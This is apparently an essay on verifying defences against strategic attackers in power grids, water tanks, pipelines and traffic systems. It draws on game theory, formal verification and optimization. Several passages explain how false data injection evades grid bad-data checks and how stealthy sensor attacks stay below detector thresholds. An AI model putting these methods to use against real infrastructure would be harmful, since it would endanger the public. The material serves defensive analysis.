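Defenders often have a rough idea of what an attacker wants but can't put exact numbers on it. Standard game theory handles this by assuming that both sides start from the same beliefs about what each might want or know, and that both know this. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, call the assumption unrealistic, because terrorists and governments would have to reveal beliefs they are trying to hide. They propose adversarial risk analysis, which is used to advise only the defender. The defender expresses uncertainty about the attacker's values and beliefs as probability distributions, then calculates what attackers with those values and beliefs would do.

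In one of their examples, the US government is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. It scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 100:

| Decision | Score if a hijacking succeeds | Score otherwise | Chance that an attempted hijacking succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 0 | 80 | 10% |
| No marshals | 10 | 100 | 80% |

The missing number is the probability that terrorists will attempt a hijacking. To estimate it, a computer draws a possible attacker at random. The draw specifies how much this attacker values success, how likely they think success is with and without marshals, and how strongly they expect marshals to be on board. The computer determines whether this attacker would attempt a hijacking, repeats the process 10,000 times and counts the attempts.

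The government thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces attackers who can analyse its decision. To estimate what they expect, it simulates the decision as they would see it. This requires knowing what probability of attack they think the government has forecast. The government has no information about that, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and ends the chain of reasoning there. It thinks there is a 20% chance that it faces a second group, whose expectations it estimates directly.

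In the simulation, 84% of the first group and 39% of the second attempt a hijacking, which gives 75% overall. The expected score is 74 with marshals and 46 without. Based on the figures in the table, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 31%, so the forecast could be far too high without changing the decision. This margin for error matters more than the 75% estimate, since the inputs were illustrative. If the recommendation did depend on the arbitrary distribution at the end of the chain, Rios and Rios Insua would advise the government to gather more intelligence.

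A second example involves deception. A defender has secretly divided its resources equally between two sites, and each site's probability of surviving an attack equals its share of the resources. The attacker will see any transfer between the sites but doesn't know the original split, and the defender believes that the attacker overestimates site 1's share. The recommended move is to transfer 15% of the total to site 2. According to the simulation, the attacker then strikes site 2 with probability 94%, because site 2 still looks weaker. The transfer raises the attacked site's overall chance of surviving from 50% to about 63%. But if the attacker chooses site 1, that site has only a 35% chance of surviving, whereas equal shares would guarantee 50% at either site.

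The method assumes that attackers choose whatever serves their goals best. Rios and Rios Insua criticise an earlier approach by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema, in which the probability of each attack was proportional to its expected value to the attacker, because an ideal attacker would never choose the second-best option. That is a fair objection for ideal attackers, but if real ones make mistakes, a model that spreads probability across several attacks may be more accurate. Rios and Rios Insua also concede that realistic problems, with hundreds of decisions and several kinds of adversary, could become intractable.

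### Choosing defences against bioterrorism

The Department of Homeland Security completed its first assessment of bioterrorism risks in 2006. It ranked 28 disease agents, and dozens of experts supplied probabilities for events such as terrorists selecting a particular target or pathogen. Parnell, Borio and three colleagues had all served on the National Research Council committee that reviewed the assessment. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), they objected, as Brown and Cox later did, that it assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as if they were natural events like earthquakes. They wanted models that use terrorists' objectives to calculate what they would do, so that the choice of attack would be an output of the analysis rather than an input.

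*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) compares the two approaches. Its alternative is a defender-attacker-defender model, in which the defender first invests in protection, the attacker observes this and chooses an attack, and the defender then tries to limit the damage. Chance still determines some events, such as whether the attacker obtains the pathogen.

The approaches can give different answers. Suppose an attack with agent X would kill 10,000 people. An attack with agent Y would kill 100,000, but terrorists have only a 50% chance of producing it, so its expected toll is 50,000. Experts think X is easier and give it a 90% chance of being chosen. The government can stockpile a drug against only one agent, which would cut deaths from that agent by 90%.

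| Stockpile | Expected deaths using the experts' probabilities | Expected deaths if terrorists choose the deadliest option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,000 | 50,000 |
| Drug against X | 5,900 | 50,000 |
| Drug against Y | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The drug against X looks better under the experts' probabilities. But if it were stocked, terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible would use Y, and the drug would save nobody. If the drug against Y were stocked instead, they would switch to X, so the drug would save 40,000 lives in expectation. A calculation that ignored the switch would give 45,000. The example illustrates two points that Parnell made in Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, that treating adversaries' decisions as hazards can change the ranking of risks and can underestimate them.

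Parnell and colleagues still use probabilistic analysis for the attackers' capabilities, the targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences. They claim that their model needs no major research programme on adversaries, only a willingness to change perspective. This seems too optimistic. If terrorists actually prefer the easier agent, buying the drug against Y leaves 10,000 deaths, while buying the drug against X would leave 1,000. Choosing the right drug therefore requires finding out what the terrorists want.

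*Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* tries to do so for al-Qa'ida and associated groups. It uses their past responses to security measures, posts on jihadist message boards and seized documents. Past responses are probably the best of these sources, because people who post online may have no part in planning attacks. The documents are closer to the planners, but the sample is small and contains only those that had been publicly released.

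### Attackers who may not respond to the defence

Some attackers choose a target without considering how well the defender has protected it. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, combine both kinds of attacker. With probability *q*, the attacker is strategic, sees the defences and strikes wherever the expected loss is greatest. Otherwise, the attacker chooses among the targets with fixed probabilities that the government knows. The expected loss from one attack is

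*q × (largest expected loss at any target) + (1 − q) × (average expected loss under the fixed probabilities).*

Shan and Zhuang applied this to 47 American urban areas and a budget of 675 million dollars, the total of one federal grant programme in 2004. In one case, the non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago, and each additional 69 million dollars spent on a city halves the chance that an attack there succeeds. Their figures give these expected losses, in millions of dollars:

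| Government's plan | Strategic attacker | Non-strategic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the attacker is strategic | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Assume the attacker is non-strategic | 57.0 | 7.5 |
| Assume each is equally likely | 24.5 | 16.4 |

A government that assumes a non-strategic attacker spends everything on New York and Chicago. A strategic attacker then attacks San Francisco, where the potential loss is $57 million. Planning for a strategic attacker is better on average unless the chance of a non-strategic one is above 73%. The hybrid plan is only slightly better than planning for a strategic attacker. When the two types are equally likely, it reduces the expected loss from $20.9 million to $20.5 million.

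The lowest such threshold in Shan and Zhuang's twelve main cases was 73%. It stayed above 58% when they varied the budget between zero and $2 billion, although they acknowledge that it can fall below 50% in extreme cases. This supports planning for a strategic attacker when there is little evidence either way. But their strategic attacker values each city exactly as the government does, so the result provides little evidence about an attacker with different goals. In the two-site example, the 20% schedule is so risky because of a mistake about the attacker's values.

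### Checking what rational attackers would do

Computer scientists have built the assumption of rational behaviour into formal proofs. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) defines rational verification as checking that a system satisfies a property in all runs where the other agents pursue their objectives rationally, rather than in every run the model permits.

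*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents a tool called EVE that performs such checks. The user describes the system, each agent's goal and a claim about the system's behaviour over time, such as "the valve never opens while the tank is full". EVE determines whether the claim holds in some Nash equilibrium, or in every one. It can also check whether an equilibrium exists and construct the agents' strategies.

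In the two-site example, suppose the attacker values site A at 1 and site B at 4, and the defender wants to verify that nobody attacks A. A worst-case check rejects this claim under any schedule, because the attacker can go to A. A check that assumes a rational attacker accepts it if the guard is at A 25% of the time, because B is then the attacker's only best choice. If the guard is at A exactly 20% of the time, the two sites are equally good for the attacker, so the claim holds for some best replies but not all. A defender should therefore ask for a claim that holds in every equilibrium, since the attacker has no reason to pick the one that suits the defender.

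Even that can miss a conspiracy, because a Nash equilibrium accounts for only one player changing strategy at a time. Suppose two intruders can overheat a reactor only by acting together. Both would profit, but each could earn slightly more by betraying the other for a reward. Overheating the reactor is then not an equilibrium, so the plant could pass a rational check. Two intruders who trust each other would attack anyway, and a worst-case proof would have to cover that attack.

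Assuming rationality doesn't necessarily make the checking easier either. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) examines games in which each player wants a high long-run average payoff. Deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies a claim in a standard temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, the same class of difficulty as checking such a claim on a system with no players. The reason to use rational verification is therefore that it can approve useful systems that a worst-case check would reject.

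Both kinds of check fail if the attacker has a move the model leaves out, but watching the attacker can also mislead a defender who relies on equilibrium behaviour. *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Shi, Han and Fu, 2023) studies a player with a hidden action. In its example, a simple football game on a grid, one player can secretly move two squares at once. That player first behaves exactly as the opponent's model predicts, then switches to a strategy that can use the hidden move when the surprise is worth most. The opponent may notice only after some delay. An attacker who has behaved as the model predicts for months may therefore have the goals the defender assumed, or may be waiting for a better moment.

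## Attackers who falsify measurements or trigger the protection

The tank's defender always knew the true water level, but real defenders depend on instruments. An attacker who can alter the readings may be able to hide a dangerous state or trick the defender into shutting down a safe system.

### Errors that agree with the grid's own equations

The control centre of a power grid collects readings from meters across the network and works out which state of the grid fits them best. Engineers call this state estimation. In a simplified linear model that they often use, the unknowns are the voltage angles at the grid's buses, the points where lines meet. The readings then satisfy

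*z = Hx + e,*

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the unknown state and *e* is the meters' errors. *H* is a table of numbers that depends only on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

If the best estimate of the state is *x̂*, the readings *z* should be close to *Hx̂*. The control centre computes the residual, *z − Hx̂*, and flags bad data if the size of the residual exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold by assuming that meter errors are random and independent, and choosing a rate of false alarms they will accept.

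Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can get around this check completely. Suppose the attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any change in the state. The altered readings are what the meters would have shown if the state had been *x* + *c*. The estimate therefore moves to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

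*(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.*

The attack leaves the residual unchanged, so if the original readings passed the check, the false ones will too, no matter how large *c* is. Lowering the threshold therefore doesn't help.

Suppose a main line supplies two towns, with one meter on the main line and one on each branch. The towns use 50 and 30 megawatts, so the main meter shows 80. If an attacker adds 10 to the first town's meter, the branch readings add up to 90, and the best fit misses every reading by about 3.3 megawatts. If the attacker also adds 10 to the main meter, the three readings agree. Operators in the control centre then believe the first town is using 60 megawatts.

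Liu and colleagues simulated such attacks on five standard test grids. The largest has 300 buses and 1,122 meters:

| What the attacker wants | Meters the attacker has to falsify |
|---|---|
| Any error that passes the check | 4 |
| A chosen error in one voltage angle, with side effects on others | At most 27 |
| A chosen error in one voltage angle, with no side effects | 10 or fewer for most angles, and fewer than 40 for any |
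| Chosen errors in ten voltage angles | 55 to 140 |

The numbers are small because most meters respond only to conditions nearby, and some voltage angles affect just four meters. Which meters an attacker controls matters far more than how many. An attacker who controlled a random 30% of them, or about 337, would have only about a 60% chance of being able to introduce any undetected error.

The attacker has to know *H* and alter readings, either at the meters or on their way to the control centre. Power companies keep the configuration secret, but Liu and colleagues thought it careless to rely on this secrecy, because maps and satellite photographs show much of a grid's layout. The longer journal version, *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), is more cautious about the attack. It notes that the configuration changes often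 because of maintenance and breakdowns, that experienced operators may notice something is wrong, and that the linear model is less accurate for large grids, which may limit the damage.

None of the simulations involved a working control centre, but *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) cites a later experiment on state-of-the-art control-centre software. False data shifted an estimate by more than 50% of its normal value without setting off the alarm, so the linear model's inaccuracy doesn't reliably reveal the attack.

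### Protecting a chosen set of meters

The obvious defence is to make some meters impossible to falsify, for example with guards, cameras or tamper-proof communications. In the two-town example, securing any two of the three meters is enough, because two correct readings determine both flows. If only the main meter is secure, the attacker can still go undetected by adding 10 to one town's reading and subtracting 10 from the other's.

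The same reasoning works for any grid in the linear model. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that to detect these attacks, operators must protect a set of "basic measurements", just enough meters to determine the whole state, and that protecting such a set is enough. Bi and Zhang extended the result to parts of a grid, showing that protecting a set of meters secures a chosen part of the state exactly when those meters alone determine that part.

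For the 300-bus grid, this means protecting at least 299 of the 1,122 meters. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) points out that this minimum is always one less than the number of buses, however many meters the grid has. Extra meters help against random errors because they make a single bad reading stand out, but they don't reduce the number that need protection.

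An operator who can't afford to secure 299 meters can start with those that determine the most important parts of the state. Bi and Zhang warn that if the operator secures meters in a random order, attackers may still be able to falsify a large part of the state until late in a long installation programme. A cheaper aim is to force the attacker to falsify at least a certain number of meters. The 2018 analysis shows how to do this by protecting one meter in each small group that an attacker could otherwise falsify together. Like N-1, this protects against an attacker with a limited budget.

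AI systems that plan with learned world models have a related weakness. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on such models carry over to the planners that rely on them.

### Proving safety without seeing the whole state

The algorithm for the winning region assumes that the defender sees the whole state. If readings may be false, the defender must track every state the system could be in and choose actions that are safe in all of them.

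Suppose an attacker can shift the tank's level reading by up to one unit in either direction. As before, the attacker controls an inflow of 0 to 3 units per step, and the defender drains 2. The level is known to be 5 at the start, and the next two readings are 4 and 6:

| Step | Levels the physics allows | Levels the reading allows | Levels still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 |
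| Reading of 4 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Reading of 6 | 1 to 6 | 5 to 7 | 5 or 6 |

The defender has to order isolation once the highest possible level reaches 8. Combining the physics with the readings gives a narrower range of possible levels than either does alone, so the defender can wait longer than if it relied only on the latest reading. The physics also limits false alarms. If the defender knows the level was 5 and the next reading is 8, the reading must be false, because the level can't rise by three units in one step.

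If the attacker can make the meter show anything, the defender learns nothing from its readings. The highest possible level then rises by one unit per step, so a defender who starts at 5 has to order isolation after three steps, even if nobody is attacking.

*Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (Elfar, Wang and Pajic, 2019) applies this idea to a drone whose satellite navigation is under attack. Whenever the drone flies north, the attacker can divert it to the north-east or north-west without being noticed. After one move the drone could be in any of three zones, and after two moves in any of five. It can try to find its true position by comparing camera images with the landscape, but this only sometimes works.

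The chance of success depends on the drone's true location, which is hidden from the drone. Standard software for solving such games can't handle this, because it only works when every player can see everything. Elfar and colleagues therefore change the order of moves in the model. The drone makes all its moves up to the next camera check, and the model applies the attacker's diversions afterwards. The drone's strategy can't depend on the diversions, because they haven't happened in the model when it chooses its moves. Elfar and colleagues show that any game with this kind of hidden information has a reordered version that simulates it, so existing software can search for a strategy.

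In both examples, the guarantee assumes a limit on how far the attacker can falsify a reading. Elfar and colleagues justify the limit by assuming that the drone would detect a larger diversion. Their proof therefore depends on the detector catching such diversions, and someone has to decide how sensitive to make it.

### How much a hidden attacker can do

A detector usually predicts the next reading and raises an alarm if the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. A lower threshold limits how much an attacker can falsify readings without being detected, but it produces more false alarms. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) studied this trade-off on a water treatment testbed.

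The researchers first attacked the sensor and the pump that control the water's acidity. One of their detectors caught every attack, but none of these attacks was designed to evade it. They then assumed an attacker who knows the detector's prediction model, test and threshold, and always stays just below the threshold. The detection rate for such an attacker is zero by definition, so they propose measuring how much damage an undetected attack can do per unit of time and comparing that with the average time between false alarms.

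By this measure, the type of test matters a great deal. Suppose a detector predicts a tank's level each second from the previous reading and raises an alarm if the new reading is off by more than 1 centimetre. An attacker who stays just within the limit can hide almost 30 centimetres of water in 30 seconds. A different detector might keep a running total,

*S(next) = max(0, S + |error| − 0.2),*

and raise an alarm when the total exceeds 1 centimetre. The attacker can then hide at most 1 centimetre plus 0.2 for each second, or 7 centimetres in half a minute.

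Most of the earlier work that Urbina and colleagues reviewed tested each reading separately. In their testbed, a controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an attacker has to hide a 0.3-metre rise to cause a spill. A detector that tested each reading separately could prevent a spill only with a very low threshold, which caused frequent false alarms, while one that kept a running total could do so with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That rate is a rough estimate, because they recorded only eight hours of normal running, enough for about three false alarms.

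The acidity results were less reassuring because no detector could keep the water's pH above 5 indefinitely. A pH below that level can damage the plant's filters and pipes. With the best prediction model, a hidden attacker needed more than five minutes to lower the pH that far, compared with less than three with the other two models. A better detector can give operators more time, but they need some other way to discover the attack before then.

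Other studies suggest that some of the improvement may be possible with few extra false alarms. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) finds that the attacker's possible impact decreases linearly with the threshold. In simulations of 1,000 randomly generated systems, operators could often set the threshold 25% below the level that rules out false alarms and still get few of them. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes attacks that an operator monitoring the alarm rate would miss, because they set off alarms at the detector's normal false-alarm rate.

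Several researchers have treated the choice of threshold as a Stackelberg game. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) reviews this work, including one game that weighs the cost of false alarms against the damage from attacks and the cost of switching thresholds. Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks*, developed a similar game for traffic lights. The operator sets the sensitivity of each detector, the attacker reprograms a limited number of lights to cause congestion, and the operator then retimes the others. The attacker's gain is

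*(extra congestion before detection × time to detection) + (extra congestion after retiming × time to full repair).*

Suppose an attack adds 500 hours of delay, summed over all drivers, for each hour it goes unnoticed. Once the operator notices it, retiming the other lights cuts the delay to 200 hours per hour, and regaining control of the lights takes another three hours. The attack then causes 1,100 hours of delay if the operator notices it after one hour and 2,600 if noticing takes four. The more sensitive setting, which lets the operator notice after one hour instead of four, saves 1,500 hours per attack. If that setting also causes 300 more false alarms a year, and investigating each one is as burdensome as 10 hours of delay, the setting is worthwhile only if there are more than two attacks a year.

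This requires an estimate of attack frequency, which a worst-case guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. The operator can avoid the estimate by deciding how much hidden damage is tolerable, then choosing, from the settings that keep the damage below that limit, the one with the fewest false alarms. For the tank, a natural limit would be a spill of any size. Congestion has no such limit, so the operator may have to estimate attack frequency in that case.

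### When the protective action is what the attacker wants

Most traffic lights have a hardware failsafe that overrides dangerous settings, such as green lights in two crossing directions. As Laszka and colleagues explain, this prevents an attacker from causing a crash directly, but not from leaving a busy road on red for too long. During a strike by Los Angeles traffic engineers in 2006, two employees allegedly did this at four intersections, and traffic backed up into the airport. The failsafe still met its specification, which covered only collisions.

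The 2021 shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor, caused much greater disruption. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on the company's business network. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), Colonial's chief executive told the US Senate that a supervisor then ordered a shutdown to keep the malware from reaching the separate network that controls the pipeline. Staff began at 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10.

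The pipeline, which had been supplying about 45% of the East Coast's fuel, did not restart until the evening of 12 May. Drivers bought fuel in a panic, many service stations ran out and prices rose sharply, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' hearing record, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). Colonial paid the attackers a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin, and the Department of Justice later recovered most of the bitcoin.

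Blount called the shutdown "absolutely the right decision". The company didn't know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, so it faced the same problem as the drone. It had to act safely in every situation it might be in, including one where the malware had already reached the controls, so the decision may well have been correct. But the company's own protective action stopped the fuel, and that response would have fully met a specification that required only that malware never disrupt the pipeline's controls.

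Colonial also gives every employee the authority to stop work if they think safety is at risk. This makes sense for accidents, because a worker who sees a leak shouldn't need permission to act. But it also means that an attacker who causes enough doubt about the control network can be as disruptive as one who breaks into it. The group behind the attack wanted money, but a group that wanted to cut off the fuel would have got the same result.

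The Triton malware caused shutdowns that the attackers apparently didn't intend. In 2017, intruders installed it on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut the plant down when it becomes dangerous. According to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, the malware was meant to stop them from working properly, but it caused a fault and the safety system carried out two emergency shutdowns.

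Shutting the plant down when the controller develops a fault is good safety practice, and here it may have prevented something much worse. But if a fault in the controller is enough to stop production, an attacker who wants that has an easier task than one who wants an explosion. Under IEC 61508, designers already consider the hazards of spurious activation. When an attacker can trigger the protection, designers also need to consider how often that could happen and how long each shutdown would last.

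### Limiting the harm of protection

The tank has the same weakness. An attacker can send 3 units in every step to cut off the supply without making the tank overflow. The level soon rises to 8, where the defender has to isolate the inflow.

With a drain of 2, the attacker can force either an overflow or an isolation from any starting level, whatever rule the protection follows. If the specification forbids both, the algorithm for the winning region removes level 10 in the first round, because the next step could raise the tank to 11. It removes level 9 in the second round, level 8 in the third, and so on until it removes the empty tank in the eleventh, which leaves the winning region empty.

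If the drain has a capacity of 3 and the defender leaves it fully open, the level can never rise, so the tank doesn't overflow and the defender never needs to isolate it. This rule doesn't use the level reading, so falsifying the reading has no effect. To make the tank overflow, an attacker would have to block the drain or send in more than 3 units, and the attacker model allows neither. The solution works only if the tank can safely run dry. If the operator needed to keep a reserve in it, an attacker could empty the tank by sending nothing, and the defender would again need a reliable reading.

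When a larger drain isn't possible, the operator can still limit how much supply an attacker can cut off. Suppose the valve can reopen immediately, and the operator reopens it as soon as the tank is empty. The level then takes at least eight steps to reach 8, and the inflow continues for two more steps after the order to close. At most 10 units are left to drain, which takes five steps. The attacker can therefore keep the inflow shut for five steps out of every 15, or a third of the time. No rule can guarantee less than a third in the long run, because an inflow of 3 has to be off for a third of the time to average no more than 2.

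The rule for reopening can matter more than the rule for isolating:

| Defence | Can the attacker cause an overflow? | Largest share of time the attacker can keep the inflow shut |
|---|---|---|
| Drain of 2, never isolate | Yes | None |
| Drain of 2, isolate at 8, reopen when empty | No | 33% |
| Drain of 2, isolate at 8, reopen after 100 steps | No | 91% |
| Drain of 3, always open | No | None |

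The second and third defences prevent overflow equally well, but a long inspection after each isolation nearly triples the harm an attacker can do. A proof that covers only overflow would not show this difference. Colonial took 15 minutes to stop its pipeline and more than five days to restart it, so most of the disruption came from the time needed to establish that restarting was safe.

The one-third limit holds even if the attacker controls the level reading completely. The defender can ignore the reading and follow a timetable that lets water in for ten steps and shuts it off for five. But this timetable stops the supply for a third of the time even when there is no attack, whereas a defender with accurate readings isolates the tank only when the inflow is unusually high.

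The specification for a protective action should therefore limit the harm from the action as well as the harm it prevents. For the tank with a drain of 2, it could be:

*For every attacker strategy in the set A, the tank never overflows, and the inflow is shut for at most 5 steps in any 15.*

The acceptable limit depends on how much the people who need the supply have in storage. This specification protects them if they have enough for five steps. With only enough for three, they will run out under the worst attack, and the operator needs a larger drain, more storage or a second source.

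## The computing cost of covering the attacker's options

The tank has only 33 states, so a person can find its winning region by hand. A power grid has thousands of components, and the number of ways to attack it grows much faster than the number of components. Suppose a grid has 10,000 components and a computer needs one millisecond to check whether the grid survives a particular loss:

| Components lost at once | Combinations | Time to check them all |
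|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 50 million | 14 hours |
| 3 | 167 billion | 5 years |
| 4 | 416 trillion | 13,000 years |

With 10,000 computers, the triples would take less than five hours, but the sets of four would still take more than a year. *The N − k Problem in Power Grids* (Bienstock and Verma, 2008) treats small values of *k* as the practically interesting case. That is probably right for attackers with explosives, though an intruder who controls a shared computer system might disable many components at once.

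Engineers who study random faults can skip most of these combinations. If each component is out of service 0.001% of the time and failures are independent, three or more will be out together for about 80 minutes a year. Ignoring all such combinations therefore changes the estimated risk by at most that much, even if every one of them would black out the grid.

An attacker who can disable three components chooses which three. If only 100 of the 167 billion triples cause a blackout, a test of a million random triples has less than a 0.1% chance of including any of them, but the attacker needs only one. An analysis can therefore leave out a combination only if something prevents the attacker from using it.

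Distance is one such limit. *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems* (Sundar, Misra and colleagues, 2019) models attackers who can hit only components near a place they choose, or only components connected to one another. If each of 10,000 places had 50 components within range, there would be at most 196 million triples to check, which would take a little over two days instead of five years. The distance limit applies to a team that travels by truck, but not to an intruder who can reach every substation over a network.

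### How hard the main problems are

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the time or memory it requires grows with the size of the input, in the worst case. These are the known results for the main problems in verifying a defence:

| Problem | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Safety game with every state written out | Time proportional to the number of possible moves |
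| Game whose moves change over time, given by a short description | PSPACE-complete |
| Building a controller from a requirement in temporal logic | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Game with chance events in which the defender sees only part of the state | EXPTIME-complete in several versions |
| Building two controllers that see different things and can't communicate | Undecidable |
| Rational verification with goals in temporal logic | 2EXPTIME-complete, or undecidable if players don't see everything |

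*Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) lists a linear-time algorithm for safety games among the standard results. The algorithm can handle a game with a billion moves, but the number of states in a real system grows quickly as parts are added. Sixty devices that are each on or off have about 10¹⁸ joint states, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need more than 36 years to check them all.

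Engineers therefore prefer to describe a system by short rules instead of writing out its states. This makes the model easier to write and read, but not necessarily easier to verify. *Temporal Explorability Games* (2024) shows that if a short description generates the moves available at each time, deciding whether one player can force the game into a target state is PSPACE-complete. Such problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but every known algorithm can take exponential time on the hardest cases.

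Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for requirements about behaviour over time, such as "after every alarm, the valve eventually closes". Building a controller from an LTL requirement means solving a two-player game. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* states that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time to solve it can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the requirement. When *n* is 10, that number has 309 digits. This lower bound doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, so faster computers or better algorithms can help only with cases that are easier than the worst.

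Many useful requirements are easier. The rule that the tank's inflow is shut for at most 5 steps in any 15 becomes a safety game if each state also records whether the inflow was shut in each of the previous 14 steps. There are 16,384 such histories, so the game has at most about 540,000 states, which a computer can handle easily. A window of 100 steps would need a more compact way of recording the past.

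Another option is a restricted part of LTL called GR(1). It covers requirements of the form "if these things keep happening, those things keep happening", such as "if the pump keeps receiving power, the tank keeps returning to a normal level". When the system's requirement and every player's goal have this form, rational verification takes polynomial time for a fixed number of players. An engineer who can express a requirement in GR(1) should probably do so, even if the result is less natural to read.

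False or missing readings make games harder because the defender has to track sets of possible states, and the tank's 33 states can form 8.6 billion sets. *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (2014) finds that the defender may need exponential memory, and that no algorithm can answer some questions when memory is unlimited. The tank is much easier because the defender knows the valve's status and the possible levels always form an unbroken range, so only 198 sets can occur. It is worth looking for similar structure in other systems of this kind before giving up on them.

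Having separate controllers can make the problem harder than having a large number of states. According to *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026), no algorithm can decide in every case whether two controllers can jointly meet an LTL requirement if each sees a different part of the input and they can't communicate. The problem often becomes decidable if the controllers can be ranked so that each knows everything the next one knows. For example, one substation could send all its readings to another. But an attacker could break this ranking by cutting the link, so the defender would have to protect the link or the proof would have to cover its loss.

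People can still prove that a particular pair of controllers is safe even when the general problem is undecidable. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes bounded synthesis, which searches for controllers of a fixed size. Any pair the search finds will work, but if it finds none, a larger pair might still exist.

### Finding the worst attack by optimization

After an attack on a grid, the operator reroutes power, adjusts the generators and, if necessary, disconnects some customers, which engineers call shedding load. An attacker–defender model looks for

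*max over attacks, min over the operator's responses, of the load shed.*

*The Value of Recovery Transformers in Protecting an Electric Transmission Grid* (Salmeron and Wood, 2015) assumes that the attacker knows the operator's best response to every attack. This assumption is conservative, but it avoids the need to model terrorists' intentions or their ability to gather intelligence.

Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) report in *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* that problems of this kind are usually NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed attack by calculating the operator's best response, but no known method always finds the worst attack quickly. There is also no known way to give a short proof, for every grid, that no attack exceeds a given amount of damage. The lack of a short proof matters more to a defender, who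 has to show that the damage is limited.

Ordinary optimization software can't directly solve a problem in which one side maximizes and the other minimizes. The usual solution is to replace the operator's problem with its dual. Every linear minimization has a dual, which is a maximization with the same best value.

Take the city that needs 200 megawatts and has three lines of 100 megawatts each. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if the attacker cuts line *i* and 0 otherwise. The operator chooses flows *fᵢ* and a shortfall *s* to

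*minimize s, with f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + s ≥ 200 and 0 ≤ fᵢ ≤ 100(1 − xᵢ).*

The shortfall *s* can't be negative. The dual of this problem is to

*maximize 200y − 100 Σᵢ (1 − xᵢ)zᵢ, with 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 and zᵢ ≥ y.*

Here *y* is the extra shortfall that one more megawatt of demand would cause, and *zᵢ* is the reduction in shortfall from one more megawatt of usable capacity on line *i*. If the attacker cuts two lines, the best choice is to set *y* and every *zᵢ* to 1, which gives 200 − 100 = 100 megawatts, the amount the operator has to shed.

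The attacker's choice and the dual are both maximizations, so the software can solve them together:

1. Write the operator's response as a linear minimization for a fixed attack.
2. Replace it with its dual.
3. Make the attack a variable again and maximize over *x*, *y* and *z* at once.
4. Replace each product *xᵢzᵢ* with a new variable that can't exceed either *xᵢ* or *zᵢ*. This works because *zᵢ* never needs to be more than 1.
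5. Give the resulting problem to standard software for problems with yes-or-no variables.

*Optimizing Electric Grid Design Under Asymmetric Threat (II)*, by Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, developed this approach for grids. The approach took up to three minutes on a grid with 48 buses. For a grid with a few thousand buses, the problem was too large even to store in a computer's memory.

*Vulnerability Analysis of Power Systems* (2015) warns that a single-level version, which replaces the operator's problem with its optimality conditions, can also exclude the most effective attack when no solution satisfies those conditions after it. This can't happen in the city example because the operator can always shed load. With a more realistic model of power flow, an engineer has to check that the operator's problem has a solution after every attack, or count any attack that leaves it without one as a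 success.

### Narrowing the search with bounds

Salmeron and colleagues later found a way to handle large grids by alternating between the attacker's problem and the operator's. Their method, from Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009), in *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids*, assumes that losing a line can't cost customers more power than the line was carrying. In the city, an attacker who can cut two lines has three possible pairs, and the method needs to examine only one:

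1. Before any attack, the operator sends 100 megawatts over each of lines 1 and 2 and nothing over line 3. Any attack therefore sheds at most 100*x₁* + 100*x₂*.
2. According to this bound, the most promising attack is on lines 1 and 2, which might shed up to 200 megawatts.
3. The operator's actual response to this attack is to send 100 megawatts over line 3. The attack sheds 100, so the worst attack sheds between 100 and 200.
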